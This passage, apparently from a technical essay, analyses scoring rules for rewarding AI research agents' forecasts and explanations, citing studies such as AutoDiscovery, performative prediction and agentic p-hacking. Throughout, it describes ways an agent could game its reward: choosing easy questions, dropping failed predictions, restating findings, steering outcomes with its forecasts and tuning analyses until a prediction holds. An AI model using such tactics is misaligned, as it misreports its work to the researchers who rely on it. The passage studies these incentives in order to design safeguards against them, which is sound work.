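The method also rewards surprising discoveries more than expected ones. If every ablation has a 20% prior chance of abolishing the effect, an agent that is certain one of them will do so expects to score 0.5 more than an agent that knows only the prior. Certainty that an ablation will leave the effect intact adds only 0.125. Even an 80% belief that an ablation will abolish the effect adds 0.375, so the agent will choose to predict that over an ablation it is certain will fail. In the grading example, Li and colleagues interpret this as rewarding students for spotting the rarer mistakes.

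### Buying evidence piece by piece

An agent can often keep gathering evidence for as long as it seems worthwhile, so a single investigation that either happens or doesn't is a simplified model. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an expert who must predict the flip of a biased coin. The expert starts out considering every bias equally likely and can buy practice flips at a cost of *c* each. An AI agent would face the same problem if it had to predict whether the ablated model will agree with one more false statement, and could try out other statements first.

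The value of one more flip is easy to approximate. After *n* flips, with a belief near *x*, the next flip will move the belief by a random amount with a variance of about x(1 − x)/n². A small movement is worth half of this variance times the curvature of the reward curve, G″(x). The expert stops when that value has fallen to *c*, which happens after about

n = √(G″(x) · x(1 − x) / (2c))

flips. More flips mean a smaller error, and averaging the resulting error over all possible biases gives

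average error ≈ 0.95 × c^(1/4) × index

where the index is the integral of (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(1/4) from 0 to 1. Neyman and colleagues call this the incentivization index. They prove that when flips are cheap enough, a rule with a lower index produces a smaller error. The comparison again needs a common scale, so they set the reward for reporting 50% to zero and the average reward of an expert who knows the bias to 1.

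The table applies these formulas when each flip costs 0.0001. It includes the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and the rule that Neyman and colleagues prove to have the lowest possible index.

| Rule | Index | Average error | Flips for a 50% coin | Flips for a 95% coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible index | 0.253 | 2.4 points | 123 | 286 |
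| Log | 0.260 | 2.5 points | 161 | 161 |
| Brier | 0.279 | 2.6 points | 173 | 75 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 2.8 points | 184 | 51 |

The log score comes within about 3% of the smallest possible error. Compared with the log score, the Brier score makes the expert work slightly harder on balanced coins but stop much earlier on lopsided ones. This is another reason to use the log score when the researchers care about rare effects.

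The choice of rule matters little here, though. Switching from Brier to log reduces the average error by 7%, and the researchers could get the same reduction by keeping Brier and paying about a third more. Under any of these rules, halving the error requires sixteen times the reward.

The theorem doesn't cover V-shaped rules, which have no curvature except at the prior. They would do badly in this setting. With the V at 50%, an expert who has seen 70 heads in 100 flips already knows which way to bet, and more flips are very unlikely to change that. So the expert would stop flipping, although the true bias could easily be 65% or 75%.

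### When the researchers don't know what the agent can learn

In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) look for the rule that performs best in the worst case across a set of situations the agent might be in. They require the honest agent's expected reward to lie between 0 and 1, but allow individual payments outside that range. If the researchers know the situation exactly, the best rule is again a V at the prior, but with higher stakes. At a prior of 80%, a correct bet earns 1, a failed bet on disappearance costs 4 and a failed bet on survival costs 0.25. The measurement is then worth 0.70, five times as much as before, provided the researchers can make the agent pay the fine.

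If the designers can list a few possible situations, they can use a linear programme to find the best rule. Its curve consists of several straight pieces. For example, if the agent's initial estimate might be either 20% or 80%, the curve must bend at both.

The familiar scores become optimal when the agent can keep collecting evidence indefinitely, so that each new piece moves its belief less than the one before. The best score depends on how beliefs move. Suppose the researchers know only a minimum variance for each movement, and it is the same at every belief. In the worst case, the agent's belief will be wherever the reward curve is flattest. Chen and Yu prove that the Brier score is the best smooth rule in this case, because its curvature is equal everywhere and no other permitted curve has a higher minimum curvature.

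Chen and Yu find that the log score is optimal when the evidence consists of coin flips. If an agent's belief x is near 0% or 100%, each flip tends to change it less, since the variance of the change is proportional to x(1 − x). The log score's curvature is proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), which exactly offsets this, so the expert in the table buys 161 flips for either coin. The rule at the top of the table differs from the log score because Neyman and colleagues minimise the average error, while Chen and Yu maximise the smallest incentive to buy another flip.

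### Agents that dislike risk

Risk aversion changes the value of information as well as the agent's report. Liu and Saona consider an agent that starts at 50%, can get information that will move its probability to 75% or 25%, and receives 1 if it names the right outcome. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the information. An agent with a risk-aversion parameter θ of 0.69 would pay slightly more, 0.263, because the information also makes its income less uncertain. As θ increases further, the amount falls towards zero, because an extremely cautious agent considers only the worst case, and it could still receive nothing after getting the information.

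They also find the best rule when θ is known, which is still a bet at the prior but with adjusted payments. With a prior of 80% and θ = 1, the rule pays as follows.

| Report | Effect disappears | Effect survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 1 | 0 |
| Below 80% | 0.64 | 1 |

Under this rule, the ten-minute measurement is worth 0.198 to the agent, compared with 0.107 under the rule designed for a risk-neutral agent. The agent can now expect a fairly high payment even without the measurement, but it risks getting much less, and the measurement reduces that risk. The bets depend only on the prior and θ, so the researchers don't need to know how informative the measurement is.

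With more than two outcomes, the best rule lets the agent choose which bets to buy. Liu and Saona take this design from a 2025 revision of the paper by Li and colleagues and adapt it to risk-averse agents. In the risk-neutral version, the agent has a fixed budget and can buy a payment of up to 1 on each outcome, at a price equal to that outcome's prior probability. Suppose the priors are 20% for the effect disappearing, 30% for it shrinking and 50% for no change, and the budget is 0.3. An agent that now believes 60%, 20% and 20% expects the highest return from "disappears", where its belief is three times the price. It spends 0.2 on a full payment for that outcome and the remaining 0.1 on a third of a payment for "shrinks". The agent thus ranks outcomes by the ratio of its belief to the prior, and the logarithm of that ratio is the information gain. The researchers still have to find the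 best budget, and Liu and Saona leave that problem open for risk-averse agents.

### What stronger incentives cost

V-shaped rules are only weakly proper. An agent that believes 95% receives the same payments for reporting 81%, 95% or 100%, so the researchers reward a careful measurement but learn only that the answer was above 80%. Li and colleagues point out that adding a little of a strictly proper score makes the honest report strictly best. With 90% V and 10% Brier, the measurement is still worth 0.133, but an agent that exaggerates from 95% to 99% loses only 0.00016, and any outside stake it has in the report would outweigh that. With equal parts of both rules, the measurement is worth 0.104 and the penalty for exaggerating is five times as large.

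The researchers also need to know the agent's prior. In a classroom they can estimate it from past marks, and Li and colleagues prove that an error of ε in the prior lowers the incentive by at most 3ε. A research agent's prior is harder to find out, because the agent may have learned something before the researchers set the payments. In the running example, the researchers put the chance of disappearance at 20%, while the agent already believes it is 80%. If they set the point of the V at 20%, the agent will bet on disappearance whether the measurement moves its belief to 95% or to 35%. The measurement therefore adds nothing to the agent's expected reward, although it would add 0.0675 under the Brier score.

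Smaller errors in placing the V do less harm, with the measurement worth 0.104 when the V is at 60% and 0.042 when it is at 90%. But the researchers can't rely on asking the agent for its prior, because it can expect 0.8 without measuring anything if it claims 20%, and only 0.341 minus the cost of the measurement if it truthfully says 80%.

If the limit on payments is flexible, a larger Brier payment is probably better. Doubling it raises the value of the measurement to 0.135, almost as much as under the V-shaped rule, and the researchers get an exact probability without having to know the prior. The V-shaped rule makes more sense when the reward has a fixed limit, the prior is public, and the researchers only need to know which side of the prior the truth is on.

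Scoring only the prediction the agent chooses also gives it no reason to be careful with the other nine ablations. It could fill in those probabilities at random, as long as none looks more valuable than the one it wants scored. The argument for this method assumes that studying the model informs the agent about all ten ablations at once. If it can study each component separately, it will study one and ignore the rest. For this case, Li and colleagues mention follow-up work in which the agent has to predict several results correctly instead of one.

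## When the agent chooses what to predict or can influence the result

Rewarding an agent only for the prediction it knows best gives it a strong reason to investigate, but this design assumes the researchers have already written the list of ablations. A research agent often writes the list and runs the experiments itself. A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy on a given question, provided the agent can't affect the answer. It doesn't stop the agent from choosing questions to raise its score or changing the result it is predicting.

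### Picking profitable questions

Suppose the researchers reward information gain and use the base rate of 20% as the baseline for every ablation. Anyone who has worked with the model knows that some components do almost nothing. If the agent correctly gives a 1% chance that disabling one of these will abolish the effect, it expects to gain 0.26 bits. Five such predictions have an expected gain of 1.3 bits, slightly more than the 1.2 bits for an honest 80% prediction about the component it studied. Even a baseline that is accurate on average can reward the agent too much, because the agent will look for the questions where the baseline is least accurate.

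An agent can also gain bits by predicting details that nobody needs, because information gain depends on how improbable a result was, not on how useful it is. For example, the agent might predict the most common second word in the ablated model's replies. If the baseline spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 words and the agent is 90% sure of the right one, the agent expects to gain about 8.5 bits. A better baseline would lower this figure, but not to zero if finding the word takes real work.

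An agent that can withdraw its failed predictions can get a positive score without knowing anything. Suppose it reports an 80% chance of success for ablations that really have a 20% chance. This normally loses 1.2 bits per prediction on average. If the agent can drop every failure, it gains 2 bits on one prediction in five and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.4 bits. It would gain about 40 bits from a hundred worthless predictions. The same thing happens without deceit when an agent writes up only the experiments that worked.

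### Paying once for each finding

The agent can restate an old finding instead of looking for new ones. It might predict that the ablation will abolish the effect on the original prompts, on reworded prompts, on shorter prompts, on a random half of the prompts and in a repeat run. If it gives each prediction 80%, the baseline gives each 20%, and all five come true, the agent scores 10 bits. But if the five results always occur together, the last four add nothing to what the researchers learned from the first, which was worth 2 bits. Scoring all five separately also raises the agent's expected gain from 1.2 bits to 6. Reporting its true probabilities still maximizes its expected score, but the agent can now get a higher score by rewording a discovery than by making another.

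The researchers can prevent this by scoring each prediction given the results of the earlier ones:

total gain = log₂(p₁/b₁) + log₂(p₂/b₂) + …

Here p₂ and b₂ are the agent's and the baseline's probabilities for the second result once both know the first, and so on. After the first success, both give the four restatements practically 100%, so these add nothing and the total is 2 bits. A prediction that overlaps only partly with the first can still add to the score. If the baseline's probability for the reworded prompts rises to 90% and the agent's is 95%, a correct prediction adds another 0.08 bits.

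However, a base rate from past experiments can't account for what the last result implies, so a person or a model has to read the results and update the baseline each time. If the update is too small, the agent is still partly rewarded twice for the same information. For example, if the baseline has risen only to 60%, an agent that reports 99% on a restatement still gains 0.72 bits over it.

### AutoDiscovery's reward for surprise

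AutoDiscovery is a research system that chooses its own questions and uses surprise as the reward. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a dataset but no research question. The model proposes an experiment, states a hypothesis about the result, writes and runs the code, and reviews the output. It then uses its findings to propose further experiments.

To measure surprise, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true before showing it the result, and 30 times afterwards. It turns the answers into Beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities that the data support the hypothesis. With k "true" answers before and m after, these are

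- before: Beta(1 + k, 31 − k)
- after: Beta(1 + k + m, 61 − k − m)

"Bayesian surprise" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later curve from the earlier one, and it counts only if the average crosses 50%. Suppose the model initially answers "true" 6 times out of 30 for the claim that the ablation will abolish the effect, which gives an average of 22%. If it answers "true" all 30 times after seeing the result, the average rises to 60% and the system records a surprise. With fewer than 24 "true" answers, the average stays below 50% and the system records no surprise.

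The formula treats 30 answers from one model as if they were 30 observations, so the weight of the initial belief is somewhat arbitrary. Agarwal and colleagues defend including the initial belief with a test on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. GPT-4o's belief started at 96%, but after it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 51%, as if the initial belief no longer counted. The formula gave 74%. In a February 2026 revision, they let users set the weight of the evidence and replaced the true-or-false answers with five grades, because forced choices tend to exaggerate a moderate belief.

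The system looks for surprises with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and the model proposes new hypotheses after reading the results along one branch. The system chooses a branch by scoring each one on the share of its hypotheses that were surprising, plus a bonus for rarely visited branches. In the original version, surprises of all sizes counted equally.

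Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than simpler search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. The tree search had no advantage over a greedy search when they replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini.

They also asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field to judge 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three people judging each. The annotators found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%. However, their average usefulness ratings were almost identical for all four rewards, between 0.78 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

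AutoDiscovery rewards results that surprise a model, which is very different from rewarding a forecast that predicted them correctly. If the model gives an 80% chance that the effect will disappear and it does, the system records no surprise, because the belief was already above 50%. If the effect survives, the system can record a surprise. Most surprises in the study moved from "supported" to "unsupported", meaning the model had rated a hypothesis likely and the data failed to support it.

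Rewarding surprise is a sensible way to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but it would be a bad way to score a forecaster. A model trained on this reward could get more of it by staying ignorant or pretending to be. AutoDiscovery avoids the problem because it uses the reward only to steer the search, not to train the model. Researchers could likewise use surprise to choose questions and separately reward the agent for information gain on its forecasts.

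A reward for surprise also favours mistakes, since a faulty analysis is more likely than a sound one to contradict the model's prior knowledge. Two annotators judged about 98% of 175 experiments to be valid and faithfully implemented, but both belonged to the research team and all the experiments came from one dataset.

### Surprises that earlier results implied

The original AutoDiscovery can also count one finding several times, because it measures the model's belief about each hypothesis without giving the model any earlier results. If one ablation unexpectedly removes the effect, the same ablation on reworded prompts can count as another surprise.

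In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) show the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its belief. They now count a surprise when the average belief moves by at least 30 percentage points. On five datasets, with three runs of 200 hypotheses each, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. Of the original surprises, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because the earlier results had moved the model's belief the wrong way. They describe 37.5% of the original surprises as spurious, which is the difference between these two figures.

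The follow-up also had human experts review the five most similar earlier results for each hypothesis. They judged that these results would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be about 18% to 44% in neuroscience and 13% to 42% in social science. The appendix meant to describe the study contains only "TBA". "Informative" is a weaker standard than "implied", so some of these findings may still have been partly new.

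When Agarwal and colleagues changed only the reward, so that it took earlier results into account, the system found almost the same number of surprises under updated beliefs as before. This is probably because the reward only influences which branch the system explores. Within a branch, the system picks at random from hypotheses that the model has already proposed.

Changing how the search chooses hypotheses worked better. The new search skips a hypothesis if earlier results move the model's belief in it by more than 20 points. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one least similar to earlier hypotheses, and it removes near-duplicates throughout the run. With 500 hypotheses per run, it found 30.62% more surprises under updated beliefs than the original search, or about 41 more. When the original search also removed duplicates, the new search's lead fell to 13.37%, or about 21 surprises,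 so removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain. The same model supplied the beliefs for both the filter and the final count, so these figures don't establish that people would find the extra results new.

When researchers reward an agent for information gain, conditional scoring stops them from rewarding restatements too much. It produces new findings only if the reward also affects which questions the agent proposes.

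### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent can influence a result by publishing a forecast. Suppose the researchers work more carefully on an ablation when the agent sounds more confident, so that raising its forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance of success by 2 points. Suppose also that the chance is 80% when the agent reports 80%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point, because it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

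The agent's best report under the Brier score is 90%, even though that report raises the actual chance only to 82%. If the agent honestly reports 80%, it scores −0.04 if the effect disappears and −0.64 if it persists, so it benefits from anything that makes disappearance more likely. Raising the report slightly does this and, as with the bonus for boldness, loses almost no accuracy. The agent therefore keeps raising its report until the penalty for further inaccuracy outweighs the benefit.

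If f(p) is the chance of success when the agent reports p, and G is the curve of an honest agent's expected reward, the best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or if G is flat there, which for the Brier score means a report of exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions about how people react, the best report between the extremes is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

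Their example of a bank run shows that the harm can go beyond a slightly inaccurate forecast. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the assumed reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. Under the Brier score, however, the system maximises its expected reward by reporting 100%, which makes the run 94.6% likely and has an expected reward of −0.054. An honest forecast of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe, but its expected reward is lower, at −0.09.

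One remedy is a scoring rule that keeps G′/G″ small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K, so setting K to 20 reduces the error in the ablation forecast from eight points to one. But the stakes then become very uneven. A small misreport at a belief of 75% lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much as the same misreport at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

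They therefore also consider changing what the agent optimises. The agent could take the current chance of success as given, report it, see how the chance changes, and report again. Starting from 50%, the ablation forecast would go to 74%, 78.8% and 79.8%, and settle at 80%. An agent that works this way has no reason to steer the outcome, but where its forecasts settle can still depend heavily on where they start. In the bank example, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%.

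Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model, penalizes experts who fail them, and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. A laboratory would probably find it easier to seal forecasts until the results are in. Nobody can use a sealed forecast to decide which experiment to run, so the researchers might seal only a random tenth of the forecasts and reward the agent only for those. The agent must not know in advance which ones they will seal.

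### Recommending an experiment

The agent's report often determines which experiment takes place. Suppose the agent recommends one ablation and receives a log score for predicting its result. Since easier predictions have a higher expected log score, the agent will recommend disabling a component that it is 99% sure does nothing rather than an ablation whose result it is only 80% sure of.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this conflict is unavoidable. A payment rule that always makes it optimal to recommend the best action can strictly reward accuracy about that action's expected value, but not about any other feature of its outcome. They propose selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the researchers value a successful ablation at 1 and a failure at 0, and sell shares in this value at prices that rise gradually from 0 to 1. An agent that believes the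 ablation has an 80% chance of success buys every share priced below 0.80, which reveals its belief. The shares also give it an incentive to recommend the ablation with the highest expected value.

The researchers have to put a value on every possible result before they can sell shares in it. The shares also give the agent a stake in success, so the agent is a poor choice to run the experiment.

### Adjusting the analysis until the prediction holds

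An agent that runs its own experiment can make a prediction come true through its choice of analysis. If the rate of agreement falls only to 14%, the agent might try other prompts, a stronger ablation or a different way of counting agreement until the figure drops below 10%. Suppose its explanation is worthless, but each of ten analyses has an independent 20% chance of showing that the effect disappeared. The chance that at least one of them shows this is 89%. An agent that plans to report the best analysis can therefore honestly forecast 89%, and it expects to gain 1.6 bits over the baseline, more than the 1.2 bits it would expect from real knowledge. Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the agent would usually need more than ten attempts to reach 89%.

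*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) studied a similar process in AI agents with assigned beliefs. In one of four cases, agents used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Half the agents were given instructions that described a pro-immigration view and half an anti-immigration view, but all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

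The two groups began with nearly identical estimates, which moved apart as the groups decided what to try next. They then chose final results that fitted their assigned views even better. The gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

Reviewing the finished reports would not have caught this. Across all four questions, 86% of the 160 reports passed a review by another AI system. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 reports, and for 78% of these a majority found no major error, although the reviewers often disagreed. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

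*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. It describes two agents instructed to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The instructions mainly distorted the agents' verdicts rather than their estimates. For example, in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1, one agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two tests succeeded. Fixing the criterion for success in advance should prevent much of this.

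Agents also make it easier for people to search for the result they want, because each further comparison takes only seconds. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), users of a company's experimentation agent asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and sometimes succeeded.

### Letting an examiner draw the questions

If an examiner draws the questions at random from a large pool, the agent can't pick those with poor baselines, collect bits on trivia or restate one finding five times. If it has to answer every question drawn, it also can't drop its failures. But somebody has to build the pool, and it may leave out the question that matters most, for example because only the agent suspects a particular component.

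Random questions also weaken the incentive to investigate, as described earlier. As a compromise, the agent can name the component while the examiner draws the details of each test, such as which prompts to use and how strongly to suppress the component. The agent can then pursue its own idea without choosing the easiest evidence for it.

### Registering predictions in advance

Registration means recording the prediction, the criterion for success and the analysis before the result exists. All registered predictions count, and the agent can't withdraw them later. The record has to cover the whole analysis. When Miao and colleagues fixed only the quantity that their agents had to estimate, a similar gap between the two groups remained. Registration leaves less room to change the analysis. If the ablation unexpectedly breaks the model, the researchers may learn more from a new analysis, but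 they shouldn't reward the agent for predictions based on it.

Registration doesn't help if the agent has secretly run the experiment first, which is easy when the model is already on its computer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem for studies that use language models to label data. Researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, along with rules for which future models qualify. They then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, which nobody could have tested in advance.

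Thomas and colleagues tried this with 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, on two tasks where the correct answer was known. In the first, a model had to detect AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, where there should be none. In the second, it judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and it should have picked the second day half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In a test they had registered themselves, it did not carry over in 6 of 7 cases.

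The 7 cases all used the same new model, so they are not independent evidence. The threshold for a false effect was also low. In the food task, a model had to favour the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which would happen about 31% of the time if its answers were coin flips. So some of the false effects were probably luck. Even so, more than a quarter of them also appeared on the next model, and researchers may have to wait months for a new release. For the ablation, the researchers could repeat the fine-tuning with a new random seed after registration. That takes more computing time, and the behaviour might end up in a different component.

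### Having somebody else run the experiment

If another person or agent runs the registered analysis without seeing the forecast, the forecaster can't adjust the result. This roughly doubles the work, and the second agent can make its own mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.4 detected extreme values in a dataset, still used a linear regression that those values distorted, and reported a false discovery. A copy of the forecasting agent would be an especially poor choice because it would probably share the forecaster's errors.

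Researchers can also check how unusual a reported analysis is. Miao and colleagues propose the "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having many AI agents analyse the data. At $1.68 each, a hundred analyses would cost $168, which is cheap for an important finding but expensive for a routine ablation. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a related check. Because agents are programs, researchers can reset an agent and rerun it on resampled data to detect and correct for its search through possible models. Both checks depend on the agents exploring a reasonable range of analyses, and agents built on one model may all overlook the same alternative.

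### Weighting by usefulness

These safeguards don't ensure that a question is useful. The researchers can multiply each question's information gain by a weight for its usefulness, for example 1 for the ablation and 0.01 for the most common second word. This reduces the expected gain for the word from 8.5 bits to 0.085. Because the weight doesn't depend on the outcome, an honest report still earns the highest expected score.

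The researchers have to fix the weight before the agent makes its forecast, and the weight must not depend on the outcome. Suppose they give the score a weight of 3 if the ablation removes the effect and 1 if it doesn't, because successful ablations are more useful. An agent that believes the effect has an 80% chance of disappearing would then report 92%, because its score would count three times as much if the effect disappeared.

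The weights also require someone to judge usefulness in advance, and people may not be good at this. AutoDiscovery's annotators gave nearly the same average usefulness rating to hypotheses from four very different searches. An agent that learns what its judges overrate can exploit the weights, just as it can exploit a poor baseline. Coarse weights are probably enough to exclude trivia, and the researchers can revise them between batches after seeing which results they used.

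## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it makes possible

The researchers wanted to know why fine-tuning made the model agree with false statements, and a forecast of 80% for one ablation doesn't tell them. They need an explanation. But an explanation is a piece of text, with no probability to put into a scoring rule. One way round this is to hand it to a simulator, a person or model that reads the explanation and predicts results the agent hadn't seen when it wrote it. The simulator predicts each result twice, once with the explanation and once without. If it gives the actual result a probability of s₁ with the explanation and s₀ without it, the agent earns

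log₂ s₁ − log₂ s₀

which is an information gain with the simulator's unaided forecast as the baseline.

Suppose the researchers hold back three ablations. In the first, they disable the agent's component throughout. In the second, they disable it only while the model writes its answer, so it still works while the model reads the user's message. In the third, they disable a neighbouring component that is just as active. Only the first ablation removes the effect.

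The vague explanation, from the opening example, is "the component may play some role in this behaviour." The specific one is "While the model reads the user's message, this component registers how certain the user sounds, and the model then agrees with confident users. The neighbouring component tracks politeness and doesn't affect agreement." The table shows the probability of abolition a simulator might report.

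| Ablation | Result | No explanation | Vague | Specific | Gain, vague | Gain, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, throughout | Effect disappears | 20% | 25% | 80% | +0.32 | +2.00 |
| Component, while writing | Effect survives | 20% | 25% | 10% | −0.09 | +0.17 |
| Neighbouring component | Effect survives | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0 | +0.25 |
| Total | | | | | +0.23 | +2.42 |

The vague sentence doesn't give a probability, so the simulator supplies one. The sentence adds almost nothing to the score because it hardly changes the forecast. The specific explanation is also riskier. It would have lost 1.58 bits if the effect had survived the first ablation too, while the vague one would have lost only 0.19.

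The argument for honesty also applies here, so the agent does best when its explanation leads the simulator to the agent's own belief, including its uncertainty. But this also leads the agent to tailor its wording to its reader. If the simulator treats every "probably" as 95%, an agent that believes 80% will choose a weaker word than it would for a more careful reader.

### Imitative generalisation

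The score can also guide a search for explanations. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) presents a simplified version of a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In its example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photos stands on snow, but some huskies in a second, unlabelled set stand on grass. A neural network trained on the first set might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky". A person would reject that rule, even though it fits the labelled photos perfectly.

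Let z be a text of instructions for labelling photos, x a photo and y its label. The proposal is to find the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + sum over labelled photos of log P(y | x, z)

The first term is how plausible people find the instructions before they look at the data. The second is how likely people consider the correct labels if they take the instructions as true. The procedure has four steps:

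1. People rate the plausibility of candidate instructions, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
2. People judge how well each label fits a photo given the instructions, and a model learns to imitate these judgements too.
3. A search finds the instructions with the highest total, while the two models keep training on the candidates it reaches.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to label the rest as they would.

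The snow rule and "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fit the labelled photos equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If people find the description of the dog a thousand times as plausible, its score is about 10 bits higher. The prior would matter less if the labelled set included a few photos of huskies on grass. If people following the snow rule gave such a photo a 5% chance of being a husky, and people following the other description gave it 90%, each photo would add 4.2 bits to the gap.

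The log prior plus the log likelihood equals the log posterior, up to a constant, so the search finds the explanation that is most probable under Bayes' rule. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that Christiano wanted z to describe a range of hypotheses with their probabilities, not just the best one. The result depends on how one measures the prior, which the next section discusses.

In this scheme, people use the explanation to make predictions, and the models only imitate them. Because a simulator has to predict from the explanation, a bad explanation produces bad predictions. It would be simpler to reward one model for accurate forecasts and penalise it if its attached explanation sounded suspicious, but nothing would tie the explanation to the forecast. The agent could get its 80% from some pattern in the component's activity that it can't put into words, and add the explanation about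 confident users because reviewers like it. Replacing that explanation with another would leave the forecast and its score unchanged.

Nobody has shown that the full proposal can work. Searching through long texts is difficult, and some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes mentions protein folding, and suspects that even dog breeds are easier to teach with pictures. An alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. But a snow detector with the note "husky detector" would fit the labelled photos just as well, and people would have to notice from the network's structure that the note makes no sense. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes later said on a podcast that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, and Christiano came to think z would have to mirror the structure of the network it replaces. These doubts concern explanations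 of everything a large model knows, and matter much less for a paragraph about one component.

### Explanations that didn't help the simulator

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tested whether existing explanation methods help a simulator at all in *ALMANACS*. They wrote yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as power seeking and sycophancy, and recorded how likely two small language models were to answer "yes". GPT-4 acted as the simulator. For each new question, it saw the ten most similar earlier questions with the model's answers and, except in the control condition, an explanation of each answer. The new questions contained phrases absent from the earlier ones, so copying the answer to the most similar question wouldn't be enough.

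The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulator's forecast and the model's actual probabilities. Lower is better. A method's average gain in log score is the control's figure minus the method's.

| What the simulator received | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
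| Words the model attended to | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients (another measure of each word's influence) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat the control. A logistic regression, which doesn't use explanations, was nearly as good, at 0.11 and 0.09. The poor result for vicuna's own reasoning came largely from one topic, situational awareness, where it raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27. GPT-4 predicted better when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be true, so explanations could affect its predictions.

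Those models are very old, but a recent test with much stronger simulators gave a similar result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from models' responses to real user prompts and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

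The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that translate a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model under study. They also did not help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the simulator, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the simulator used them.

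The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Output from one tool, the natural-language autoencoder, described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The simulator therefore had to guess causes from words that appeared near each other. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers used fine-tuning to implant a behaviour for the tools to find. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy and the ranking of edits, not log score, so they could have missed an improvement in calibration alone.

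### Training explainers on a simulator's predictions

The results are better when researchers train a model to write explanations that predict. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) began with a case where the log score applies directly. They taught a language model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then asked it to state the biases. For half of the coins, the model had seen only flips. On 40 of these, they rewarded it with the log probability of its own flips under the bias it stated. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 70% scores −0.88 bits per flip, and stating 50% scores −1.

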